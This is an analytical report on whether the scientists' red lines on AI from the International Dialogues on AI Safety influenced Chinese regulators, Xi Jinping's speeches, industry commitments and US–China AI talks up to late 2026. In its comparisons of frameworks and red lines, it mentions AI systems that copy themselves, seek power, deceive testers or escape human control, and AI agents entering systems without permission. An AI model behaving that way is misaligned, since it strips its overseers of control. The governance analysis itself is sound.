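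A drafter could have taken the initiative's general ideas from the Bletchley Declaration, or from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where AI developers promised to define thresholds of risk at which they would act. But neither could have supplied the Chinese sentences that the initiative shares with the Venice translation.

A harder objection is that the Chinese signatories may have been copying themselves. Xue had led the drafting of a Chinese paper that called AI safety a global public good, published two months before the Venice signatories used that phrase in their title. If he or Yao also suggested the Venice sentences on institutes and red lines, the two advisers were reusing their own words in the initiative. The text would still have passed from the dialogue to the network, but that would not show that foreign scientists had changed the Chinese advisers' views. The advisers might have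 written something similar without attending the meetings.

The initiative passes the tests of timing and wording easily, and those of route and rival sources with some reservations. It is good evidence that the dialogues influenced texts the advisers were involved in. It fails the test of changed conduct, since nobody had to test, delay or redesign a model because of it. By June 2025, Singer and colleagues had seen no move by the network towards testing models itself.

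It is also evidence about a network rather than the state. CnAISDA is not a party or state body, so the initiative is not an official text. But CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and an official may well have read the draft before it went to Paris. If so, that official left the words "red lines" and "existential" in both the Chinese and English versions. Even so, agreeing to a call for early warning at a side event in Paris did not oblige anyone in Beijing to decide which Chinese model would trigger a warning.

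## Whether the wording reached China's leaders and regulators

CnAISDA's drafters copied wording from the dialogues, but no party or state body issued their text. Eight documents that party and state bodies issued between September 2021 and July 2026 might also contain the dialogues' wording. The closest match with the Beijing red lines is in a standards committee's framework, not in anything Xi Jinping has said. In most of the other texts, the matching words are older than the dialogues or too common to trace to them.

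### "Always under human control"

In September 2021 Xue Lan's committee asked that AI always remain under human control. The Chinese government made the same demand in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Xi (2026) repeated it almost word for word in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July.

The norms predate the dialogues, so they cannot have borrowed from them, and the initiative is very unlikely to have done so. MIRI dates the Foreign Ministry's text of the initiative to 20 October 2023, the last day of the Oxford meeting, and the Oxford statement appeared eleven days later. Xi's speech came after the dialogues, but by then the phrase had been government policy for almost three years.

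The phrase is better evidence that Xue influenced the state. Sheehan thinks the initiative echoed the 2021 norms and turned one ministry's guidance into a principle that the top leadership endorsed. The dates fit his account, and the wording is close. But the norms belonged to the Ministry of Science and Technology and the initiative to the Foreign Ministry, and there is no public record of who carried the phrase from one ministry to the other.

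Chinese diplomats also had their own version of the idea. In July 2023, three months before the scientists met at Oxford, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries must "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI quotes him comparing AI to a runaway wild horse and asking that people be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zeng Yi, who sits on Xue's committee, briefed the Security Council on AI in the same month, so an adviser may have had some part in this too.

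### The Third Plenum

The party's Third Plenum met in July 2024, four months after the Beijing dialogue. Its decision contains one clause on AI safety, which Sheehan translates literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The timing means the dialogue could have influenced the clause, but the wording doesn't resemble the red lines. It sets no threshold and no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a government worried only about fraud and faulty chatbots could have written it.

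The decision lists AI among public-safety hazards, which suggests that the leaders had large-scale harm in mind, but many people besides the dialogues' signatories had been warning of that, and China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration. The same passage asks for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosafety, so the party was already using the language of early warning there nine months before Xi used it for AI.

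An opinion article published in the *People's Daily* in the weeks after the plenum came closer to the signatories' concerns. Its author asked for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. This supports reading *anquan* to include the safety of the most advanced models, though a newspaper article can't settle what the Central Committee meant.

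In spring 2025, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, wrote that the plenum's call had "yet to bear any substantive fruit".

### The regulators' framework of 2024

The next text was far more detailed. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September, and the Cyberspace Administration published it on its own website. The Venice dialogue took place the same month, too late to influence a document of this length, so any borrowing must have come from the Oxford or Beijing statements.

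The English text does not use the words "red line", but it describes most of the dangers on the Beijing list, as the comparison below shows.

| Beijing red line | Nearest passage in version 1.0 | Missing from version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and self-improvement | AI might start "conducting self-replication" | Self-improvement; the need for human approval |
| Power seeking | AI might seek "external power" and try "to seize control from humans" | A ban |
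| Weapons | AI could make it much easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | A ban on models that give such help |
| Cyberattacks | People could use AI to launch "automatic cyberattacks" | Attacks that a system starts by itself; any level of damage |
| Deception | None | The whole red line |

The first two rows come from a single sentence, which is the strongest evidence in any official text that ideas like those in the Beijing statement reached Chinese regulators. Six months earlier, the signatories had put replication and power seeking at the top of their list. However, the framework also warns that AI might become "self-aware", which is not on the Beijing list. It leaves out deception and spreads the dangers across three sections, so its structure doesn't match the Beijing list.

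Researchers who worry about advanced AI have written for years about systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and resist control. A drafter could have found these ideas in English-language papers, in Gao Wen's 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, or in the Beijing statement. There is no public sign that a signatory helped draft the framework. The drafters did acknowledge one source, the government's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which they wrote that the framework was meant to implement.

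The passage on weapons probably has a different origin, which may be China's rules against the spread of weapons. Its heading refers to "dual-use items and technologies", an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. The drafters listed missiles alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and elsewhere told developers to obey export controls when supplying models abroad.

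#### Registration above a threshold

Another possible trace is TC260's proposal to register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". The Oxford and Beijing signatories had already asked for registration above a threshold. TC260 based its threshold on both computing power and capability, as the Beijing signatories had, and also proposed registering systems used in particular industries.

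But the European Union's AI Act and the American executive order of October 2023 had already set thresholds of this kind, attaching duties to models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. Chinese regulators follow foreign rules closely, so either is at least as likely a source as a statement by two dozen scientists. Unlike those rules, the framework gives no number, so a developer couldn't tell from it which models to register.

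#### Danger without a prohibition

The English phrase "loss of control" occurs once in version 1.0, in a passage about accidents that improper use or an outside attack might cause in finance, transport or medicine. The danger that AI might seize control from people appears separately, as the last of the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order.

The recommended measures against ethical risks hardly address self-replication. The first is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The second is to set up effective emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Nothing requires developers to test a model for the ability to copy itself before they release it.

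One measure in the framework does limit what a model can do. Developers should exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from a model's training data, so that a would-be attacker can learn less from it. This is the framework's closest equivalent to a red line on weapons, but it restricts only the training data. The finished model might still work out dangerous steps from ordinary chemistry or biology.

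The framework is a set of recommendations, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it. Its timing is consistent with influence from the dialogues and its wording is close to theirs, but no route from the dialogues to the framework is known, and there are several other possible sources. This is weak to moderate evidence that the wording came from the dialogues.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

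On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's summary, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities as well as "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called the request for these systems one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level document to date.

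#### The case for an echo

The ChinaTalk contributor argues that this language is closer to the documents CnAISDA handed out in Paris two months earlier than to previous party statements. The contributor cites CnAISDA's call for early-warning thresholds and concludes that the thinking of Andrew Yao and Xue is "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy".

There is some evidence that the wording could have reached China's leaders through Xue, who signed the red lines. He has lectured at Politburo study sessions three times, most recently on emergency management in 2019, according to ChinaTalk. The new phrases seem to come from that field. None of the lectures was about AI, but they show closer access to the top leadership than his seats on state bodies would suggest.

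Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment drew a similar conclusion in DigiChina's collection of expert comments. He called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and thought they lent credibility to CnAISDA, which seemed to be gaining influence. He also thought Xi had borrowed his description of AI as a "global public good" directly from dialogue statements such as the one from Venice.

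#### The phrase in Chinese

This last piece of evidence fails because the wording differs in Chinese. Xi called AI a 国际公共产品, an *international* public good, while the Venice statement uses 全球公共产品, a *global* public good. The ChinaTalk contributor, who otherwise sees the advisers' influence in the session, attributes the confusion to a mistranslation in Xinhua's English report.

The meaning also differs. The Venice signatories called AI *safety* a public good, since every country gains when one country prevents a catastrophe. Xi was speaking of AI itself and its benefits for poorer countries. In his 2026 speech, Xi used the same Chinese term to describe China as a provider of international public goods, and his examples mostly concerned training and cooperation. Even if the wording had matched exactly, it could have come from Xue's earlier paper instead.

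#### The case for stock phrases

Governments arrange monitoring, early warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics. Official texts had applied versions of all three to AI, or to related hazards, before CnAISDA existed. Zhang Jun asked the Security Council in 2023 for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms". The Third Plenum's passage on biosafety combined monitoring with early warning. Version 1.0 of the regulators' framework included real-time risk monitoring by companies, as well as emergency plans and drills.

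In DigiChina's collection, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI add two more precedents, the 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. The plan is a particularly likely source because officials had revised it two months before Xi spoke.

Xue's committee wrote the norms, which complicates this reply. If Xi's staff took the idea from them, Xue may have influenced the Politburo after all, but through work he did before the dialogues began.

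The similarity to CnAISDA's initiative is also weaker than it first appears, because the word "thresholds" is missing from both its Chinese version and Xi's remarks. The remaining similarity is the term "early warning" (预警), which Chinese officials also use for typhoons. Xi did not specify what anyone should monitor, or at what point a warning should lead to action.

#### The lecturer and his preparation

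The choice of lecturer gives little reason to think that China's leaders were echoing the dialogues' wording. Zheng Nanning works on computer vision and pattern recognition and has rarely discussed large models in public, according to AI Safety in China. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted in the DigiChina collection that the summary mentions neither large language models nor general-purpose AI. She found the summary remarkably consistent with earlier party messages.

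Zheng, however, has also warned that people have used technology to "stymie societal development and even cause disasters for humanity", according to ChinaTalk's profile of him. If a lecturer encouraged Xi to speak more strongly about risk, it could have been Zheng, acting independently of anyone in CnAISDA.

But officials work on the lecture with the expert they choose. One professor said his 2013 session took more than three months to prepare, and there can be up to three rehearsals. The ChinaTalk contributor guesses that preparations for the AI session began in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek's successful releases. That would be a month before CnAISDA launched, although Xi's staff could have added a phrase later.

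Others were raising similar worries with the leadership that spring. In February Lu Chuanying, a scholar of international relations at Tongji University, argued in a journal managed by the *People's Daily* that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. He proposed a coordinating institution, citing the American AI safety institute as a model. Ten days before the Politburo session, Chen Yixin, who as minister of state security hardly needs CnAISDA to reach Xi, wrote in the party's theoretical journal that AI was increasing technological risks and called for better risk assessment.

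The timing of Xi's remarks in April 2025 is therefore consistent with influence from the red lines, but their wording is only weak evidence of it. Xue could plausibly have passed the wording on, but other sources are more likely. Study sessions do sometimes affect policy, as when the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted Xi's remarks from a 2019 session. But Wagner and Zhou pointed out that China's standards agencies already had detailed work plans for AI, so new standards after April 2025 would not by themselves show that the session had caused them.

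### From the Action Plan to version 2.0

The Foreign Ministry published a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. The scientists' Shanghai meeting had ended the day before, so the plan can't reflect its statement. MIRI singles out the plan's passage on safety, which calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The phrase is too general to link to any of the earlier dialogues, and it continues a theme of the government's 2023 initiative.

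TC260 then released version 2.0 of its framework on 15 September 2025, with a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European office that follows Chinese standards. China's national computer emergency response centre was the main developer, working with AI institutions, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *New AI Safety Governance Framework Unveiled* (2025). A signatory might work at one of those institutions, but that would show only a possible route for the wording to reach the framework.

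The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks in more depth, and quotes its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This refers to losing control of dangerous knowledge because AI makes it easier to obtain, not to losing control of AI systems. The signatories in Beijing covered this danger in their weapons red line, and AI systems that escape human direction in others. The quoted list includes missiles, as version 1.0 did, so the drafters were probably expanding their own earlier text.

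Grading also has a history within China. The government's 2023 initiative included a testing system based on levels of risk, and version 1.0 proposed classifying and grading AI systems.

Chinese commentary on version 2.0 mentions foreign influences but not the dialogues. An expert named Hong told China Daily that the new version aligned China further with international norms and responded to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reproduces part of the Cyberspace Administration's statement, which describes the aim as safe, trustworthy and controllable AI. Hong and the statement both use vocabulary that governments and international organisations have shared for years.

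### Xi and loss of control

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi told his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese phrase is 防范失控, and 失控 is an ordinary word for losing control of something. In DigiChina's collection on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo session in January, but he was discussing future technologies in general.

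Xi's phrase does name one of the signatories' main fears. He used it after they had asked for limits on dangerous systems in four of their five statements, so they could have influenced him. But Zhang Jun had expressed much the same idea at the United Nations before the first dialogue. Xi also used the ambassador's image of a horse, saying that China wants its "fine steed of AI" to gallop with both speed and stability.

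Xi also repeated the trio of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, then spoke of strengthening the "line of security". The Chinese term, 安全底线, means a *bottom* line of safety or security, which suggests a minimum standard to maintain, though an English reader could take the translation for a red line. The Chinese text does not contain the terms for red line, threshold or self-replication.

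Xi distinguished "inherent and secondary risks", which Arcesati thinks might indicate concern about flaws in the design of models. That is possible, but "inherent" risks were already one of the two main categories in TC260's version 1.0. That category covered bias, false output, model theft and interruptions in the chip supply. The fear that AI might seize control from humans was in the other category, risks in applications. If Xi's speechwriters used the regulators' classification, the word "inherent" is little evidence that he was concerned about systems escaping control.

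The word "control" has a similar problem. Arcesati reports that an essay published in the party's top theory journal a day before the speech defined human control broadly enough to include preserving people's judgement and power. A person who relies on a chatbot for every decision would have lost control in this sense, even if the chatbot did what its developer intended.

The Foreign Ministry's summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept the demand that AI always be under human control but omitted the sentence about loss of control. The ministry seems not to have considered loss of control the main message, though an official may only have been shortening a long speech.

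The speech coincided with two new government documents: the National Development and Reform Commission's action plan for cooperation on AI development and the Cyberspace Administration's initiative on governing AI agents. In the DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan quotes the action plan on "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South" and the initiative on "respecting diverse governance models". Both lines are about relations between countries, and the action plan uses the language of public goods for development policy instead of safety.

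Opinions differ on whether the speech will change what companies must do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Such tests could bring Chinese policy closer to the signatories' proposals. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies build products on. Xi also encouraged open-source AI in the speech. Regulators cannot recall every copy of a model once anyone can download it, so a government that took the red lines seriously would need to test such models especially carefully.

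### What the companies promised

Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments. These are not official texts, but the people behind them had much closer links to the dialogues than the drafters of the official texts are known to have had.

The AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is at the state-affiliated think tank CAICT, issued its first safety commitments in December 2024. A longer set, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, followed on 26 July 2025 at a session that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai. CAICT's president presented it together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton attended the session. The head of an innovation centre under the National Development and Reform Commission gave a speech there, which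 fits Singer and colleagues' guess that the commission supports the network.

Two CAICT staff members signed the scientists' Shanghai statement that same week. However, the seven commitments do not contain the terms "red line" or "loss of control" in English or Chinese, or anything about models that copy themselves or deceive their testers. This suggests that a signatory's presence is not enough to get red lines into a Chinese text.

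The nearest phrase is in the first commitment, where companies promise to "define realistic security and safety risk baselines" (基线) that suit "actual needs". Each company sets its own baselines and may decide what to do when a model fails to meet them, so they are much weaker than the Venice thresholds. They look more like a loose version of the promises AI developers made at the Seoul summit. Sheehan notes that Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign those promises.

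The second commitment is to have specialists look for weaknesses in a model by attacking it before its release. For large models, companies are to concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on uses in fields such as industry, education, medicine, finance and law. The listed priorities do not include testing whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into networks, though a company could add such tests.

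CAICT and its partners expanded the 2024 commitments by adding international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier AI. This suggests that CnAISDA's members moved the companies' promises a little towards the scientists' concerns. However, the new commitment on frontier risks is to assess how people might abuse AI systems in high-risk settings. It does not cover the danger that a system might escape its developers' control.

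In the commitments, companies promised to be more open about their safety measures and the risks of their models. Publishing safety test results is a basic way to do this, but Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had done so with any release over the past year, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The count doesn't show how many had published such results before the commitments, or which of the ten had signed them. Thorbecke also reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But Chinese models became much more capable in those months, which would be reason enough for researchers to do more safety work.

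### The texts compared

The last column rates only the trace from the dialogues, except where it names an adviser.

| Document | Matching words | Likelier source | Strength of trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | AI always under human control | Xue's committee | None; older than the dialogues |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | The same | The 2021 norms or Chinese diplomats | None; moderate for Xue |
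| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Supervision of AI *anquan* | Public-safety and national security planning | Very weak |
| Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Self-replication; seeking power; registration above a threshold | AI safety research and foreign rules, possibly including the Beijing statement | Weak to moderate |
| Industry commitments, December 2024 | None known | The Seoul commitments | None known |
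| Politburo summary, April 2025 | Early warning; "public good" | Emergency management; development diplomacy | Weak; somewhat stronger for Xue |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Safety governance framework | The government's 2023 initiative | None known |
| Industry commitments framework, July 2025 | Risk baselines; frontier risks | The Seoul commitments | Weak, despite a clear route |
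| Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Loss of control over weapons knowledge | Version 1.0 and rules against the spread of weapons | Weak |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Loss of control; early warning; human control | Earlier state texts and speeches | Weak |

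## Red lines in the US–China talks on AI

The Chinese state could also encounter the dialogues' ideas in negotiations with the United States. If American officials proposed a red line, Chinese negotiators would have to take a position on it and might ask people such as Fu Ying or Xue Lan for advice. The two governments began talking about AI again in 2026, and both say that people must stay in control of it. But another unofficial dialogue is closest to these talks, and its participants propose different red lines from those of IDAIS.

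### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the centre that Fu leads at Tsinghua have convened a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, four years before IDAIS began. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report from September 2026, names two participants: Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Sisson and Jiang write about how armed forces use AI, how one country could mistake an accident for an attack, and how nuclear-armed rivals should communicate when a machine does something unexpected. IDAIS is mainly about what AI systems may become able to do, whoever owns them. Fu has taken part in both, since she also signed the Beijing red lines.

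Reuters reports that the dialogue's work "helps inform official discussions" but does not identify an official who used it. Some of the work is public. Sisson and Jiang, for example, published their latest proposals shortly before a summit, when officials on both sides were preparing papers on the same subject. The rest presumably reaches officials through private briefings.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

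Some people claim that the dialogue prepared the first government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, or that it led to a statement on nuclear weapons by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping six months later.

The dialogue plausibly helped the US–China talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the claim that it prepared them is unproven. By then the experts had been meeting for more than four years, and they could have told officials which subjects the other side was willing to discuss. But Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold such talks, so the governments had a reason to meet whatever the experts did. The two sides issued no joint statement in Geneva, so there is no agreed text to compare with the dialogue's papers. A delegate's account of using those papers, or an agenda that followed them closely, would be good evidence, but neither is available.

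The second claim competes with a stronger explanation. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In early May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Existing US policy can therefore explain why Biden agreed to the statement, without any influence from an unofficial dialogue.

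Xi's reasons for agreeing are unclear. Fu and her colleagues may have helped to persuade Chinese officials that the proposal was not a trap. Or Xi may have agreed because he was giving up little. The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so a computer could still produce the warning on which a leader bases that decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whom Reuters cites, called the principle an important point of convergence, but she also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

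Neither claim would show that IDAIS had influenced the governments. The Beijing statement came out two months before the delegations met in Geneva. Its red line on weapons is about AI that helps people design them, and none of its red lines covers who may order their use.

### Nuclear command, cyberattacks and a hotline

Sisson and Jiang's proposals of September 2026 extend the nuclear principle. Sisson argued that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

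Jiang proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without a shared definition, the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy for their machines.

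Jiang's red lines limit how AI is used, whereas the Beijing red line on cyberattacks limits what AI is able to do. An army could build a system that can shut down a power grid by itself and still respect Jiang's red lines, as long as it never aimed the system at a protected target without a human order. Under the Beijing statement, nobody should build such a system. Governments will probably find Jiang's version easier to accept because it lets them keep their weapons.

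His third proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the response for an attack, the first government could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or to say that it was still investigating.

The existing military hotline has a poor record. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership decides on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A hotline for attacks that unfold in minutes would need staff authorized to answer immediately.

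Reuters reported that neither government publicly endorsed the proposals. The table lists them alongside the Beijing red lines and the governments' announcements between September and November 2026.

| Subject | IDAIS in Beijing, 2024 | Sisson and Jiang, 2026 | The two governments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No AI system may substantially help people design them | AI may not decide to use them or attack nuclear command systems by itself | No separate rule announced |
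| Cyberattacks | No AI system may be able to carry out seriously harmful attacks alone | Only people may start attacks on nuclear command or strategic infrastructure | A person takes part in major military operations, by the American account |
| Replication, power seeking, deception | A red line on each | None reported | None announced |
| Accidents | No red line | A military hotline | A channel for "AI incidents", not yet defined |

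### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials had argued for the new talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument applies even for people who have no interest in red lines.

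The talks began in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two sides agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Four days later Xi was at the White House. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

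The summit produced two agreements on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The governments would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but continued to use its own.

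The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the agreement, notes that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several American analysts suggested which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected that one trigger would be an AI agent entering websites or other systems in either country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes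 a hospital. Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and wanted both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command.

The channel is only weak evidence that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue influenced the two governments. Jiang had asked for a hotline only days before the summit, but according to InfoCom, Bessent had already concentrated on creating a channel in his preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. The intrusions by AI agents that summer had also given both governments a reason to want one. Jiang, moreover, had wanted a line between the armed forces, which is not what the governments created. The channel is even weaker evidence of influence by IDAIS, because a channel for incidents is used only after something has gone wrong, when a red line has already failed.

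### Who spoke for China

The change of negotiators may matter more to the advisers than the agenda. A senior Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, but in New York it was led by He, who runs China's trade negotiations with the United States. According to the Commerce Ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部:中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), He and Bessent held the AI talks as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI. It was the first only within the trade consultations, since officials had already met in Geneva.

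On 8 October a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry when the next meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the Chinese department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行?* (2026). Her answer suggests that her ministry was not in charge, though she may just have been avoiding the question.

This probably makes it harder for the dialogues to influence the state through diplomats. Fu's old colleagues are at the Foreign Ministry, whose arms control department handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. A paper on nuclear command systems would have expert readers in that department. Trade negotiators have less reason to read it, and they can exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chips. Still, the Foreign Ministry announced the summit's results, and its officials may well have advised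 He's team.

He Lifeng, the lead negotiator, headed the National Development and Reform Commission until 2023. Singer and colleagues suspect that this agency supports CnAISDA. If they are right, Xue and Andrew Yao might have an easier way to reach him than Fu does, though this is speculative. The accounts of the New York talks name only He on the Chinese side, so they don't show whether any adviser was consulted.

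### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report that quotes him, lists hacking of infrastructure, biological weapons and out-of-control AI agents among the risks of shared concern. These overlap with the Beijing red lines, but the list is AFP's description of the problem, not an agenda.

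Bessent's aim is also close to the London signatories' request for tests that could delay a model's release, but comparing testing methods does not oblige anyone to delay a release. The Trump administration also had its own reasons to raise the subject. In June it had issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security that promoted the evaluation of advanced models.

The main result concerned the military use of AI. On 20 November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

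The evidence for this agreement is weaker, however. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any of the written statements released after the meeting. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is the Chinese government's usual wording. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that China's Foreign Ministry didn't mention any specific limits on military systems.

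The public accounts fit two explanations. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, and his officials may have preferred not to publish it. Or Xi may have repeated his usual sentence about human control, and Bessent may have taken it as a commitment about military operations.

Jiang had warned in September about this kind of agreement. Bessent spoke of a person being "involved", which is a weaker requirement than control. A person would be involved even if one officer approved an operation in the morning and let software choose every target for the rest of the day. One question in the Czech report is whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how it would apply the rule or check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

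Trump's remarks suggest that he and Xi discussed AI in little detail. He told NBC that they both thought it good to have safeguards, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In the same week, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Trump is therefore unlikely to propose the Beijing plan of international audits and conditional market access, so Chinese negotiators have not had to decide what they think of it.

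### The round due on 27 November

The next round of the official dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Taiwanese newspaper reported that officials were preparing it within the trade consultations and were still settling its agenda and participants. Its outcome is unknown, so it is not evidence for or against the influence of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

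Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for Caixin, that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Beijing signatories had already answered that question by putting the burden of proof on developers. Since Abiri called it the next subject, he presumably thought the governments had not yet dealt with it.

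VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. Chan likewise considers an arms control agreement for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Response levels or red lines

Liu Chong, of a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, argues that graded response levels would work better than the abstract red line the scientists propose.

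The incident channel is one reason a negotiator might agree with him. If an AI agent from one country broke into a shop's website in the other, the governments could exchange a technical note within a week. If the agent shut down a hospital, officials might have to speak within hours, and if it entered a nuclear command system, the leaders would have to speak at once. With such a scale, officials would know what to do in each case, whereas with a single red line they would know only whether someone had crossed it. They could also agree on the lower levels first and leave the hardest case for later.

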